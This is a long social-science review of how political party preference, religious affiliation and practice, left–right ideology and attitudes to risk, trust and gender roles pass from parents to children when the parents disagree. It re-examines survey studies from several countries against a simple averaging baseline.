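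The scale also helps to explain why the disagreement term pointed the wrong way. Averaging log-odds predicts that nearly 7% of children with one Christian Democrat and one VVD parent will have no preference, although the figures in the matched homes were only 4% and 5%. The actual share in the mixed homes was 4%. Measured against that prediction, disagreement appears to give children a party, when in fact they were about as likely to have one as children of matched homes. (These are calculations from the raw percentages, while the published model also adjusted for religion and class.)

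### Belgian triads

The Dutch study relied on what children believed about their parents, whereas *Political equality within the household?* (Boonen, 2017) used a Belgian survey that questioned each parent and the child separately. The survey began in 2012 with 3,426 pupils aged 15 and 16 at 61 Dutch-language schools. It yielded 2,085 complete triads, nearly five times as many as the Michigan study, in a country with even more parties to choose from. Of these triads, 1,430 took part again a year later.

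In Boonen's study, parents and children rated how likely they were ever to vote for each party, on a scale from 0 to 10. A parent's rating in 2012 predicted the child's rating in 2013 for all four parties analysed, after allowing for the child's own earlier rating. Each extra point from a parent was associated with a later rating from the child that was about 0.1 points higher, with similar results for mothers and fathers. Jennings and Kenneth Langton had argued in 1969 that children are more likely to agree with the parent they are closer to, whether that is the mother or the father. Boonen's averages are compatible with this.

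Because these ratings come from the parents themselves and precede the child's by a year, they are better evidence of influence than resemblance measured in a single survey. But Boonen's model can't show whether disagreement between parents reduces transmission beyond their separate effects, because it adds the mother's and father's effects together and has no term for whether they agree. If one parent rates the Greens at 8 and the other at 2, the model predicts almost the same rating from the child as if both parents had rated them at 5.

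Among parents who supported different parties in 2012, 20.3% of the mothers had switched their voting intention to the father's original party a year later, and 19.8% of the fathers had switched to the mother's. Among children who had agreed with neither parent, 10.4% switched to the father's party and 16.7% to the mother's. Many of the disagreements found in a survey of teenagers who side with neither parent may therefore be temporary, and so may some of the disagreements between parents. A study that surveys families only once will mix lasting disagreements with ones that would have disappeared by the next election.

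### American voter files

A more recent American study by Iyengar and colleagues compared matched and mixed homes using the 2014 voter file. They inferred families from details such as address, age and gender, and found about 4.1 million parent-child pairs in states where people register by party. They also used voting in primaries and other information to estimate which registered independents leaned towards a party.

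When the parents agreed, 85.6% of the children shared their position and 10.5% agreed with neither parent. When the parents differed, the match rate was 39.4%, and 25.4% of the children agreed with neither parent. The two figures for parents who agreed should add up to 100% but total 96.1%, so they must be based on slightly different cases or definitions.

If the 10.5% divided evenly between the other two positions, the baseline for mixed homes would be about 5% of children taking the position neither parent holds, and the extra loss would be about 20 points. The true baseline may be higher because many mixed couples include an independent. Even if it were twice as high, the extra loss would be about 15 points, and with this many families, chance is not a plausible explanation.

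Errors in identifying families could inflate the number of homes where the parents appear to support different parties, and the number of children in those homes who match neither parent. If the file lists a couple and their lodger's son at one address, the method may take him for their child, though he has no particular reason to share their party. Two housemates of similar age and different gender can also pass for a married couple, and they are more likely than real spouses to differ in party. When Iyengar and colleagues looked only at homes with two adults, agreement between spouses was 79.9%, close to their original figure of 80.5%. That makes large errors about couples less likely, but it doesn't test for errors about children, because a home with two adults can't contain two parents and an adult child.

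Iyengar and colleagues believe that agreement between parents has become more important since 1965, partly because children now know their parents' parties better. In their 2015 survey, only 4% of children put a partisan parent in the opposing party. The researchers may be right, but they are comparing teenagers' answers to interviewers in 1965 with adults' official party registrations in 2014. Their 2015 survey can't resolve this problem because one sample consisted of couples and the other of parent-child pairs, so it didn't include both parents and a child from the same family.

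In the same survey, parents who discussed politics with their spouse every day had a match rate of 81.2% with their child, compared with 63.3% for those who almost never did. If couples who agree also talk about politics more, some of their apparent advantage may come from the talking.

### Florida households

Smith and Wang (2025), in *House party?*, also used a voter file, from Florida in 2014. They looked at households with at least one registered voter aged 18 to 20 and at least one aged 35 to 60, and predicted the youngest voter's party. When all the parent-aged adults were Democrats, the youngest voter was 20 points more likely to register as a Democrat than when those adults belonged to no party. The equivalent figure for Republicans was 29 points. These estimates control for the young voter's own race, gender and citizenship history.

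Smith and Wang expected that young people in mixed households might feel cross-pressured and register with no party, but their model cannot show whether this happens. It uses the percentages of Democrats and Republicans among the older adults, and assumes that the effect of each changes smoothly as the percentage rises. A household with one Democrat and one Republican therefore gets half of each effect. To test whether mixed households reduce party registration further, they would need to add a separate term for those households or compare Democratic, Republican and mixed households directly.

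Another limitation is that Smith and Wang, as they acknowledge, cannot confirm that anyone in a household is related. The abstract mentions more than 683,000 households, but the analysis covers 224,271, containing 648,967 voters. The test statistics printed beside the main effects are all below 2, which would normally mean that none of the effects could be distinguished from zero. With so many households, a mistake in calculating the statistics seems more likely.

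### What happens as mixed couples become rarer

Iyengar and colleagues found that the share of married couples who agree on party rose from 73.2% in 1965 to 81.5% in 2015. Couples made up of a Democrat and a Republican fell from 13.0% to 5.8%. (Their estimate of 80.5% from the 2014 voter file is higher than Hersh and Ghitza's 71%, probably because they assigned many independents to a party.)

Most of the rise in party agreement seems to happen before couples marry. Among recently married couples, agreement rose from 54.3% in 1973 to 73.9% in 2014. Iyengar and colleagues also found that, among couples who lived apart in 2014 and together in 2016, 64.7% agreed before they shared a home and 67.7% agreed afterward. So people now choose partners from their own party more often, and parents who differ are a smaller and probably less typical group than in 1965.

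Over the same period, agreement between parents and children rose by 5.6 points, from 68.6% to 74.2%. The shift from mixed to matched couples would raise the figure by about 3 points using the match rates from the 430 Michigan triads, or by nearly 4 using those from the 2014 voter file. On either estimate, the change in who marries whom accounts for more than half of the increase.

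## Religion when parents differ in faith or practice

Parents can differ over religion in three ways. They may belong to different religions, like a Protestant mother and a Catholic father. One may have a religion and the other none. Or they may share a religion but one may practise it more than the other, like a Catholic wife who goes to Mass every Sunday while her Catholic husband stays at home. Researchers will count this last couple as matched if they ask only about *affiliation*, the religion people say they belong to, but as mixed if they ask about *practice*, such as how often people go to church.

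Americans whose parents had two different religions follow either parent noticeably less often than the additive baseline predicts. The results are close to the baseline for people with one religious and one non-religious parent, and for people with one parent who went to church and one who didn't.

### What children of mixed-faith couples become

The most detailed American figures on affiliation come from Pew Research Center's 2016 report on interfaith homes, based on 5,000 people surveyed in spring 2015. "No religion" covers atheists, agnostics and people who described their religion as "nothing in particular".

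| Parents | Now Protestant | Now Catholic | Now no religion | Now another religion | People surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both Protestant | 80% | 2% | 13% | 4% | 1,838 |
| Both Catholic | 16% | 62% | 19% | 3% | 1,016 |
| Both without a religion | 29% | 7% | 63% | 1% | 200 |
| Protestant and Catholic | 38% | 29% | 26% | 7% | 339 |
| Protestant and none | 56% | 3% | 34% | 7% | 357 |
| Catholic and none | 20% | 32% | 42% | 5% | 159 |

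A Catholic parent's match rate is 62% when the other parent is also Catholic, 29% when the other is Protestant and 32% when the other has no religion. Nearly all of the drop from 62% to 29% is what we would expect from averaging families with two Catholic parents and families with two Protestant parents. Among people with two Protestant parents, 2% are Catholic, and the average of 62% and 2% is 32%, only 3 points above the actual rate for a Catholic with a Protestant spouse.

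The same averaging gives a baseline for every figure in the mixed homes, shown here in brackets.

| Parents | Now Protestant | Now Catholic | Now no religion | Either parent's position | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protestant and Catholic | 38% (48%) | 29% (32%) | 26% (16%) | 67% (80%) | 13 points |
| Protestant and none | 56% (54.5%) | 3% (4.5%) | 34% (38%) | 90% (92.5%) | 2.5 points |
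| Catholic and none | 20% (22.5%) | 32% (34.5%) | 42% (41%) | 74% (75.5%) | 1.5 points |

The 13-point difference in the top row is probably not due to chance, which could move the figure by about 5 points either way, or somewhat more after allowing for the survey's weighting. The relative influence of the two parents hardly affects the difference, because similar shares of people with two Protestant parents (82%) and two Catholic parents (78%) are now Protestant or Catholic. Which parent was Catholic also matters little. Catholic mothers passed on their religion far more often than Catholic fathers did, but the share of people with either parent's religion was 67% with a Catholic mother and 63% with a Catholic father.

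The General Social Survey figures that Bisin and colleagues used show an extra loss of 11.9 points, close to Pew's 13, but they cover about 86 Protestant–Catholic homes, while Pew's survey had four times as many. The Catholic share fell below the baseline in the older figures, but in Pew's it was mainly the Protestant share that did, so it isn't clear which religion loses more. About 10 of Pew's 13 points are people with no religion.

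In homes with one religious and one non-religious parent, the extra loss is small enough that it could be due to chance. For Protestants with a non-religious spouse, the margin of error is about 4 points, so a large extra loss is unlikely. For Catholics, it is nearly 8 points, so a moderate extra loss is possible.

### Why two religions may be different

One possible explanation is that having no religion lets the child of a Protestant and a Catholic avoid siding with either parent, much as some Dutch children with one Labour and one VVD parent chose D66. If one parent already has no religion, a child who chooses none matches that parent, so this doesn't count as a third outcome. Similarly, the Dutch figures showed little or no extra loss when one parent supported D66. The explanation is only a conjecture, since Pew did not ask people whether they had been avoiding a choice.

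The Bisin–Verdier model fits these results less well. It assumes that children copy somebody outside the home if their parents fail to teach them, which implies that the extra loss should grow with the share of outsiders who hold neither parent's position. *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?* (Alper, Tevington and colleagues, 2025) reports that 40% of US adults were Protestant, 19% Catholic and 29% without a religion in 2023–24. That share is therefore 41% for a Protestant and a Catholic parent, 31% for a Protestant and an unaffiliated parent, and 52% for a Catholic and an unaffiliated parent.

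The losses were 2.5 points in Protestant–none homes and 1.5 in Catholic–none homes. Even after allowing for chance, these are too small if all mixed couples teach less effectively than matched ones by the same amount. In that case, the 13-point loss in Protestant–Catholic homes would imply losses of about 10 and 16 points. Either couples with one religious partner teach almost as well as matched couples, or the children of mixed couples are not simply copying outsiders.

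Pew's figures for people raised by one person also bear on how agreement works. Of those with a single Catholic parent, 58% are Catholic, compared with 62% of those with two. For Protestants the figures are 75% and 80%. A second parent of the same religion therefore seems to add rather little. What cuts the match rate roughly in half for Catholics is a second parent who pulls in a different direction. (Some of the absent parents may have shared the religion too, and may have passed it on before they left.)

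### Two reasons for caution

The first reservation is that people from Protestant–Catholic homes are younger on average than those in the baseline group, and younger Americans are more likely to have no religion whatever their parents were. In Pew's survey, couples with two Protestant partners raised 48% of the oldest generations but only 24% of Millennials, while the share with one Protestant and one Catholic parent barely changed. According to Alper and colleagues, 35% of adults under 30 who were raised in a religion now have none, compared with 13% of those aged 65 and over. At those rates, moving 10% of a group from the oldest ages to the youngest would raise its unaffiliated share by about 2 points. The actual age difference seems to be roughly that large, so age probably explains 2 of the 10 extra points in the unaffiliated share.

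The choice of scale makes a bigger difference. Averaging log-odds instead of percentages, with equal weight for both parents, predicts that 71% of people raised in Protestant–Catholic homes will have either parent's religion and 24% will have none. Most of the extra loss disappears, and chance could account for the rest. But the same calculation predicts far too many Protestants (54%) and too few Catholics (17%). It fits only if the Catholic parent gets about two-thirds of the weight. It then predicts 40% Protestant, 31% Catholic and 25% unaffiliated, close to the actual 38%, 29% and 26%. On that scale, the figures are consistent with a strong influence from the Catholic parent and very little effect of disagreement.

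Some older evidence does point to a strong Catholic influence. In a 1974 national sample of Americans aged 13 to 18, Nelsen (1990), in *The Religious Identification of Children of Interfaith Marriages*, found that the children of Catholic–Protestant couples tended to be Catholic, particularly if the mother was. This Catholic influence outweighed that of a Protestant mother. Children were more likely to be Protestant if their mother was a conservative Protestant than if she was a liberal one. Among the children of conservative Protestants married to Catholics, more sons than daughters had no religion.

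Nelsen's teenagers mostly still lived with their parents, while Pew's respondents were adults of all ages. That may be why Catholics lead in Nelsen's study and Protestants in Pew's. Only 62% of people with two Catholic parents are Catholic as adults, so a Catholic lead at 15 could easily disappear by 40. Alper and colleagues found that 46% of Americans who had changed religion did so before they turned 18, so a survey of teenagers would miss more than half of them.

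Nelsen also found that when only one parent had a religion, the child was more likely to have none if the non-religious parent was the mother. In Pew's survey, the mother was the religious parent in 83% of such homes, so the survey's close fit to the baseline may not hold for homes where only the father is religious.

Broad religious categories can overstate how much of a parent's religion is passed on. Of the people with one Protestant and one unaffiliated parent, 56% are Protestant, but only 24% belong to the Protestant parent's own denominational family, such as the Baptists or the Lutherans. To find out whether disagreement between parents makes switching between denominational families more common, researchers would need the same figures for people whose parents belonged to the same one.

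### One churchgoing parent in Britain

The extra loss seems to disappear when the trait is churchgoing instead of affiliation. In *Religion in Britain*, Voas and Crockett (2005) used two long-running surveys and concluded that British parents pass on only about half of their religiosity, while parents without a religion almost always pass on that absence. Transmission was as weak for belief as for affiliation and attendance.

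*Sociologists and faith* (2005), a pastor's blog post about the article, reports that children with two churchgoing parents had about a 48% chance of becoming churchgoing adults, and children with one had half that chance. Churchgoing meant attending at least once a month.

The additive baseline predicts this halving, so the halving alone is not evidence of a penalty for disagreement. If children of two non-attenders practically never become churchgoers, the baseline is the average of 48% and nearly 0%, or about 24%. Even if 5% of them did, it would be only 26.5%.

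When parents' influence is additive and non-attenders hardly ever raise churchgoers, who marries whom does not affect how much churchgoing declines in the next generation. Suppose every couple has two children. If 100 churchgoers marry one another, the 50 couples have 100 children, of whom 48 go to church, so the number of churchgoers falls by about half. If the same 100 people all marry non-attenders instead, the 100 couples have 200 children, of whom 24%, again 48, go to church.

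Pew's figures for Protestant–Catholic couples lead to a different conclusion. If a hundred such couples had two children each, about 52 of the children would have no religion. The baseline suggests about 32 if the same people had married within their own religions. These figures imply that marriage between Protestants and Catholics increases the number of people without a religion, provided the couples are otherwise like those who marry within their religion.

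The British and American results also differ on how well non-religion is passed on. In Pew's survey, 37% of people with two unaffiliated parents had taken up a religion. A non-religious parent in the United States therefore has less influence than one in Britain, where religion has continued to decline. Humanists UK's *Non-religion is the new normal*, a campaign group's account of newer British Social Attitudes data, reports that six in ten adults under 35 have no religion. It quotes Voas saying that each generation is less religious than the one before.

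### Attendance in 37 countries

McPhail (2019), in *Religious Heterogamy and the Intergenerational Transmission of Religion*, analyzed data on 41,941 adults in 37 countries from a 2008 international survey. Respondents reported each parent's religion and how often each parent had attended services when the respondent was a child. About 4% had parents of two different religions, 6% had one unaffiliated parent and 7% had two unaffiliated parents.

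McPhail's outcome scale combined how religious people considered themselves, how firmly they believed in God, how often they prayed and how often they attended services. It had an average of 0 and a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, of 1. The model compared people only with others in the same country and adjusted for age, sex, education, family situation and whether they lived in a city. For comparison, women scored about 0.28 higher than men.

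Parents' attendance was "high" if they went at least once a month, "low" if they went less often but at least once a year, and "never" if they went less than once a year. People with two "high" parents were the comparison group, with a score set at 0, and people with two "never" parents scored 1.063 lower. For people with one "high" and one "never" parent, the additive baseline is the midpoint, −0.532. The table gives the same calculation for the other combinations. For affiliation, the comparison group was people whose parents shared a religion, and people with two unaffiliated parents scored 0.817 lower.

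| Parents | Actual score | Midpoint of matched homes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High and low attendance | −0.250 | −0.266 | +0.016 |
| High attendance and never | −0.460 | −0.532 | +0.072 |
| Low attendance and never | −0.756 | −0.797 | +0.041 |
| One religious, one unaffiliated | −0.404 | −0.409 | +0.005 |
| Two different religions | −0.104 | 0 | −0.104 |

None of the three rows on attendance shows an extra loss, and all three groups were slightly more religious than the midpoint. The difference for high and never is small, but with standard errors below 0.02, it is more than chance would produce.

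McPhail nevertheless concludes that differences in parents' attendance are associated with lower religiosity. This is correct for his comparison, since people with one parent who attended at least monthly are less religious than people with two. But the two groups also differ in how much churchgoing they saw as children, which a comparison with the midpoint takes into account.

In *The intergenerational transmission*, Storm and Voas summarise social learning theory as giving weight to both the strength and the consistency of parents' behaviour. (They also note that twin and adoption studies have made parents' direct influence a contested subject.) McPhail's results suggest that strength matters a great deal and consistency very little. Children whose parents both went to church a few times a year scored −0.531, even though their parents were perfectly consistent. Children with one parent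 who went regularly and one who never went were more religious, at −0.460.

The −0.460 is an average, so it could come from a mixture of devout and indifferent people, most of whom match one parent or the other quite closely. The published results don't show whether this is the case.

Voas and Storm (2020), in *National context, parental socialization and the varying relationship between religious belief and practice*, point out that belief in God is widespread among non-attenders in relatively religious societies, whereas most non-attenders in more secular societies don't believe. Parents who differ in attendance may therefore agree about God in one country and disagree in another. McPhail's model adjusts for each country's overall religiosity but gives a single estimate for all countries, which could hide an extra loss where non-attendance usually means disbelief.

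### Where the loss in two-religion homes comes from

The bottom row of the table is the exception. Both parents have a religion, so the midpoint is 0 and the whole shortfall of 0.104 is extra loss. This loss is real but modest, a little over a third of the gap between women and men.

The gap for people whose parents had two different religions disappears when McPhail also adjusts for parents' attendance, with an estimate of +0.028 that is indistinguishable from 0. These people were less religious because their parents went to services less often, and those whose parents attended as often as same-religion couples were just as religious as those couples' children. The gap for people with one unaffiliated parent shrinks from −0.404 to −0.125. With the same adjustment, the gap for people with two unaffiliated parents is −0.329. Having one unaffiliated parent therefore shows no extra loss, since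 its gap is less than half as large as the gap for having two.

Attendance could explain the loss in two ways. People who were never very devout may be more willing to marry outside their religion, in which case their children would have been less religious even if each parent had married someone of the same faith. Or couples of two religions may stop going to services because they can't agree which to attend, so that their disagreement does reduce transmission. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations because respondents reported their parents' attendance only for their own childhood, long after the wedding.

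Pew Research Center's survey allows a rough check on whether weak commitment could also explain the 13-point loss in affiliation. In it, people raised in a single religion were much more likely to keep it if religion had been important in their home. Among those with an exclusively Catholic background, 73% are Catholic if religion was very important to the family and 38% if it was not. Averaging the Protestant and Catholic figures at each level of importance gives the result expected from an equally committed Protestant–Catholic home if disagreement had no effect.

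| Importance of religion to the family | Protestant or Catholic as adults | No religion as adults |
|---|---|---|
| Very important | 86% | 11% |
| Somewhat important | 75.5% | 21% |
| Not too or not at all important | 64% | 29.5% |
| Actual Protestant–Catholic homes, all levels | 67% | 26% |

Children of Protestant–Catholic couples turn out much like children of same-faith couples who didn't care very much about religion. But low commitment could explain the whole loss in affiliation only if religion was unimportant in about three-quarters of the mixed homes and somewhat important in the rest, which would mean it was very important in none of them. Among people whose parents shared a religion, 52% said it was very important to their family. The figure was considerably lower in mixed homes, which also practised religion less, but it was unlikely to be zero. Weak commitment therefore probably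 explains only part of the loss.

McPhail measured something else, so this doesn't contradict those findings. Someone who no longer calls herself Protestant or Catholic, but still prays and believes in God, counts as a third outcome in Pew's figures and may score quite well on McPhail's scale. Children whose parents have different religions may give up the labels more readily than the beliefs. McPhail also had a separate attendance figure for each parent, which is probably a better guide to commitment than a single rating of the family. Both studies rely on adults' memories of childhood, though, and people who have left a religion may remember their homes as less religious than they were.

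### Newer surveys

Research from 2025 and 2026 provides more information about how religious the home was than about which parents agreed. In May 2025, Alper and colleagues asked 8,937 US adults whether the people who raised them had the same religion as each other. Of these, 61% said yes, 16% said no, 7% said their parents were not religious, and the remaining 16% or so had been raised by one person. The share who reported different religions is lower than in Pew's 2015 survey, perhaps because respondents in 2025 judged for themselves what counted as the same religion, whereas Pew had compared the two parents' affiliations in 2015.

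Alper and colleagues report adult religion by how religious the childhood home was, but not by whether the parents' religions matched. They rate homes on a scale from 0 to 8 that combines attendance, talk about religion, activities such as saying grace, and the respondent's own description of the household. Among people raised in a religion, 82% of those from the most religious homes still had it as adults, compared with 77%, 62% and 47% in the three less religious groups. That 35-point range is nearly as large as the gap in the Protestant match rate between people with two Protestant parents and people with one Protestant and one Catholic parent.

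The 2023–24 Religious Landscape Study, which surveyed 36,908 adults, found retention rates of 70% for people raised Protestant, 57% for people raised Catholic and 73% for people raised with no religion. These rates can't replace the baseline figures for matched homes because they include people from mixed homes, such as a woman raised Catholic by a Catholic mother and a Protestant father. They also leave out any loss that occurred when parents chose their child's religious upbringing.

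The Institute for Family Studies report *Passing the Torch* (2026) finds that childhood practice strongly predicts adult practice among adults aged 25 and over who were raised as Christians. These adults were also more likely to have kept the faith if their parents had a good marriage and if they had been close to their parents. The Israeli study *The distance between the religious values of parents and those of children in Israel* cites research in which even parents who shared a religion had children noticeably less religious than they were.

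Children may keep their parents' values without keeping the religion behind them. *Families play a key role in passing on religion*, a University of Münster account of a 2025 study covering five countries, describes values that parents justify on religious grounds but their children see as general, liberal values with no religious basis. A survey of affiliation would record these children as having lost their parents' religion, though a survey of values might show that they agree with both parents.

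## Ideology, values and other attitudes when parents differ

People can usually say whether they are Catholic, but being left-wing, cautious or trusting is a matter of degree, so surveys measure these attitudes on a scale, often from 0 to 10. Counting exact matches makes little sense here, because a daughter who scores 6 and a mother who scores 7 would count as a mismatch even though their scores are close. Researchers instead look at how closely children's scores follow their parents' scores, and whether they follow less closely when the parents' own scores are far apart.

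### Averages and distances

When parents score 2 and 8 on a left–right scale, a son who scores 5 matches neither. He would count as a third outcome in a table of matches, but 5 is exactly the score the additive baseline predicts.

To test for anything beyond averaging, researchers can give the distance between the parents its own terms in the equation. With scores counted from the national average,

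child = a + b × average + c × distance + k × average × distance

*b* is how much the child's expected score rises with each extra point in the parents' average. *c* moves all children of differing parents in the same direction, such as towards being less religious. If *k* is negative, children follow their parents' average less closely the further apart the parents are, which is the equivalent, on a scale, of extra loss.

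If a country's average score is 5 and children typically end up halfway between that and their parents' average, two parents who both score 3 will have children who average 4. Parents who score 1 and 5 also average 3, so their children would average 4 too if disagreement had no effect. If those children average 4.5 instead, disagreement has halved the parents' influence.

The son who scored 5 doesn't help us test this, because his parents' average is the same as the country's. We would expect him to score about 5 whether he had absorbed both parents' views or ignored them.

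### Place identity in Catalonia

Rico and Jennings (2012), in *The Intergenerational Transmission of Contending Place Identities*, applied a version of this test to whether people in Catalonia feel Catalan, Spanish or both. They had answers from both parents and a child aged 16 to 35 in 343 families. Their four-step scale ran from 0 (only or mainly Spanish) to 1 (only Catalan). In 41% of the couples, the parents gave different answers.

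Rico and Jennings picked one parent at random from each couple and used that parent's score to predict the child's. When the parents agreed, the coefficient was 0.69, so children with a parent at the Catalan end of the scale scored 0.69 higher on average than children with a parent at the Spanish end. The coefficient shrank as the distance between the parents grew, and was about 0.38 for parents one step apart. They conclude that disagreement makes transmission less efficient.

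However, a coefficient for one parent would shrink as the parents' scores move apart, even if disagreement had no effect. When the parents agree, the chosen parent's score is also the other parent's score, so the coefficient includes the influence of both. When one parent is at 0 and the other at 1, their average is 0.5 whichever parent the researchers choose, so the coefficient should be zero. Averaging alone would therefore reduce it by 0.69 over the full range of distances. The estimated reduction was 0.92, with a margin of error of about 0.4. Jennings, Stoker and Bowers used the same method in 2009, so the same objection applies to their evidence on agreement.

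Rico and Jennings also ran an equation with both parents' scores for the 142 families in which the parents disagreed, which allows a fairer comparison. The coefficients were 0.40 for fathers and 0.37 for mothers, a total of 0.77. Children of disagreeing parents thus followed their parents' combined position at least as closely as children of agreeing parents did. These figures show no loss of parental influence, although a loss of perhaps a fifth could have gone undetected by chance.

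When parents disagreed, children followed the parent of their own sex more closely. Among sons, the coefficient was 0.51 for the father and 0.27 for the mother. Among daughters, it was 0.24 for the father and 0.50 for the mother. The two coefficients add up to almost the same total for sons (0.78) and daughters (0.74).

In the same survey, the correlation between parent and child was 0.34 for left–right position, compared with 0.53 for place identity. But after Rico and Jennings adjusted for the family's language, birthplace, education, income and neighbourhood, the coefficients for a parent's position were about equal, at 0.36 for left–right and 0.33 for place identity. Much of the resemblance in place identity seems to come from surroundings that parents and children share. *The formation of left-right identification* (Rico and Jennings, 2016) later found strong support for direct transmission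 of left–right positions too, and found that its strength depended on the parents' place identities. Catalan parents who agree about left and right may still differ in place identity, which affects how well they pass on their left–right position.

### Left and right in Germany and Switzerland

*Political socialization, political gender gaps and the intergenerational transmission of left–right ideology* (Van Ditmars, 2023) is the largest study of left–right positions with answers from both parents. It covers 2,802 young people in Germany and 2,025 in Switzerland, all under 36. Van Ditmars sorted everyone into left (0 to 4), centre (5) and right (6 to 10). By this measure, the parents disagreed in 45% of the German families and 49% of the Swiss ones.

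Children were 14 to 21 points more likely to be in the same block as a given parent if the other parent was in it too. Van Ditmars takes this as support for social learning theory. But a gap would also appear if each parent made a separate contribution and the two simply added up. The last column below shows how large that gap would be, estimated from the published percentages.

| Country and parent | Gap in match rate between agreeing and differing parents | Gap expected from adding the parents' contributions |
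|---|---|---|
| Germany, mothers | 14 points | about 12 points |
| Germany, fathers | 17 points | about 17 points |
| Switzerland, mothers | 18 points | about 16 points |
| Switzerland, fathers | 21 points | about 17 points |

The calculated contributions account for most of the gap in every row, and chance could explain the rest. The calculation is rough because it uses rounded percentages and ignores Van Ditmars's adjustments for age, education and social background. It also estimates the contributions using agreeing and differing parents together, so the estimates will include part of any real penalty for disagreement.

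Van Ditmars ran a more direct test using the children's positions on the full scale, with children of two centrists as the comparison group. Among Swiss sons, having a left-wing mother and a centrist father was associated with a position 0.78 points further left, and having a left-wing father and a centrist mother with one 0.70 points further left. These differences add up to 1.49 points, but sons of two left-wing parents were 2.02 points further left. The additivity check from the transmission table therefore gives an agreement bonus of 0.54 points here.

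The bonus was only marginally significant, with a standard error of 0.32. The bonuses for two right-wing parents in Switzerland (0.43), two left-wing parents in Germany (0.23) and two right-wing parents in Germany (0.08) were not statistically significant. Still, all four bonuses are in the same direction, so a small effect of agreement is quite possible.

Even if the bonus is real, agreement might not be the cause. "Left" covers scores from 0 to 4, and someone who scores 1 is probably less likely to marry a centrist than someone who scores 4. If so, left-wing parents who share their partner's leaning are further left on average than those who don't. Including each parent's exact score in the equation would help to separate this from an effect of agreement. Van Ditmars also suggests that couples who agree, particularly on the left, may be more political and discuss politics more, but the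 surveys didn't measure this.

Children whose parents differed, especially sons, tended to cluster around the centre. If one parent is on the left and the other on the right, averaging their positions on a scale would put the child in roughly the same place. The Dutch pupils' drift to D66 may have been a similar kind of averaging.

In contrast to the Catalan study, Van Ditmars found no tendency for children whose parents differed to follow the parent of their own sex. Daughters were further left than sons under almost every combination of parents. When one parent was left-wing and the other right-wing, daughters were therefore more likely to follow the left-wing parent, whether that was the mother or the father.

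### Risk and trust

In *The Intergenerational Transmission of Risk and Trust Attitudes* (2008), Dohmen, Falk and colleagues used a German survey to study 3,751 children and both their parents. Half of the children were over 23. Each person rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and answered three questions about trusting other people.

If either parent's willingness to take risks was one standard deviation higher, the child's was about 0.16 standard deviations higher. Children's trust was related to both parents' trust, but more strongly to the mother's. Parents and children also had similar attitudes to risk when asked to imagine having 100,000 euros and choose how much to put into a lottery that would either double the stake or halve it. For each extra 1,000 euros a parent chose to invest, the child chose to invest about 250 euros more.

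The main equations add these two separate parental effects together and have no term for whether the parents agree. A child whose mother is one standard deviation above average and whose father is one below would therefore have the same expected score as a child of two average parents.

Dohmen and colleagues found that spouses resemble each other, even when recently married. In the published version, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2012) describe this similarity as enhancing a parent's ability to pass on an attitude. That can be true without any interaction between the parents' influences. If a mother is one standard deviation more willing to take risks than average, her child's expected score is 0.16 above average when her husband is average, and 0.32 above when he is as willing as she is. Her own influence is the same in both cases, but in the second her husband's is added to it.

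When Dohmen and colleagues left one parent out of the regression, the other's coefficient rose by about half, from 0.16 to roughly 0.24. A correlation of around 0.5 between spouses would produce an increase of this size. In a study that questions only one parent, that parent's estimated influence would therefore include part of the other's.

### When one parent's view prevails

Attitudes towards gender roles show a clearer interaction, but not the one social learning theory predicts. In *Mothers, Fathers and the Intergenerational Transmission of Gender-Role Attitudes* (2020), Perales, Hoffmann and colleagues studied 1,806 Australians aged 14 and 15. Mothers and fathers had similar influence overall, but if one parent held egalitarian views, the other parent's views made less difference to the child's attitudes.

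Suppose children of two traditional parents score 50 out of 100 for egalitarianism and children of two egalitarian parents score 80. If the parents' influences simply averaged, children of mixed couples would score 65. The Australian pattern implies a higher score, say 75, because one egalitarian parent accounts for most of the increase and a second adds little. Perales and colleagues conclude that egalitarian attitudes pass between generations more readily than traditional ones.

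School, friends and television could also produce this pattern if they reinforce the egalitarian parent's views. The scale might contribute too, because a second egalitarian parent can add little to the score if one is enough to bring most children close to the top. Either way, the result counts against the idea that both parents must always hold a view for it to pass on well.

### The same ideology, a different party

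A child can score close to a parent on a scale and still choose another party. Durmuşoğlu and colleagues (2023), in *The Intergenerational Transmission of Party Preferences in Multiparty Contexts*, surveyed 751 pairs of Dutch adolescents (aged 14 to 20) and parents to see how this happens.

Researchers found two routes from a parent's politics to the child's party. In the first, the parent's party directly predicts the child's party. In the second, the parent's positions on the left–right scale and on particular issues predict the child's positions, which in turn predict the party the child prefers. Left–right positions mattered more than issue positions in the second route. How often parent and child talked about politics affected the strength of both routes.

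Suppose a mother votes Labour and her son adopts her left-wing outlook but decides that Green Left suits it better. If we compare only their parties, she has failed to pass on her politics, although he may be just as left-wing as she is. Such cases should be common in the Netherlands, where parties rise and collapse quickly. According to a University of Amsterdam account of Linet Durmuşoğlu's research, Dutch parents often change party themselves, so their position on the left–right scale may be more stable than their party and easier for children to inherit.

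Each pair in the study included only one parent, so it can't show what happens when parents disagree. But it suggests that some of the extra loss among Dutch pupils with parents in different parties came from pupils changing party without changing ideology much. Durmuşoğlu found that adolescents also influence their parents' party choice and left–right position, so some of the resemblance between them will have started with the child.

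### Perceiving a view and accepting it

Children have to work out what a parent's view is before they can adopt it. In 1985, the psychologists Judith Cashmore and Jacqueline Goodnow distinguished how accurately children perceive a parent's view from whether they accept it.

*Puzzling parents?* (2023) applies the distinction to Dutch adolescents, who found it harder to perceive a parent's left–right position correctly than the parent's party. They adopted the positions and parties they perceived, correctly or not, at similar rates. Talking about politics with their parents made them more likely to perceive both correctly. Adolescents who were more knowledgeable or politically engaged were better at perceiving left–right positions, but no better at perceiving parties. Whether adolescents adopted what they perceived depended instead on how important they considered their parents' opinions.

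Agreement between parents could help in three ways. It could make their view easier to perceive, since a child who mixes up what each parent said will still get it right. It also repeats the view and removes a rival example. The additive baseline already allows for these last two effects, so they would produce extra loss only if they were more than additive.

Perception is different, because confusion about what parents believe can weaken both parents' influence at once. For example, if children of agreeing parents correctly perceive the shared view 90% of the time and accept it in three-quarters of those cases, about 68% will adopt it. If disagreement lowers correct perception to 70% and the acceptance rate stays the same, only about 53% will adopt a view from either parent. This is one way mixed couples could be less effective at passing on their views, as Bisin and Verdier assumed.

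If disagreement reduced transmission mainly in that way, the penalty should be larger for left–right positions, which are harder to perceive, than for parties. There is little evidence of this so far. In the German and Swiss families, the match rate with a given parent fell by up to 4 points more than addition predicts, and by about 2 points more on average. The equivalent figure for party choice among Dutch pupils was 2 or 3 points.

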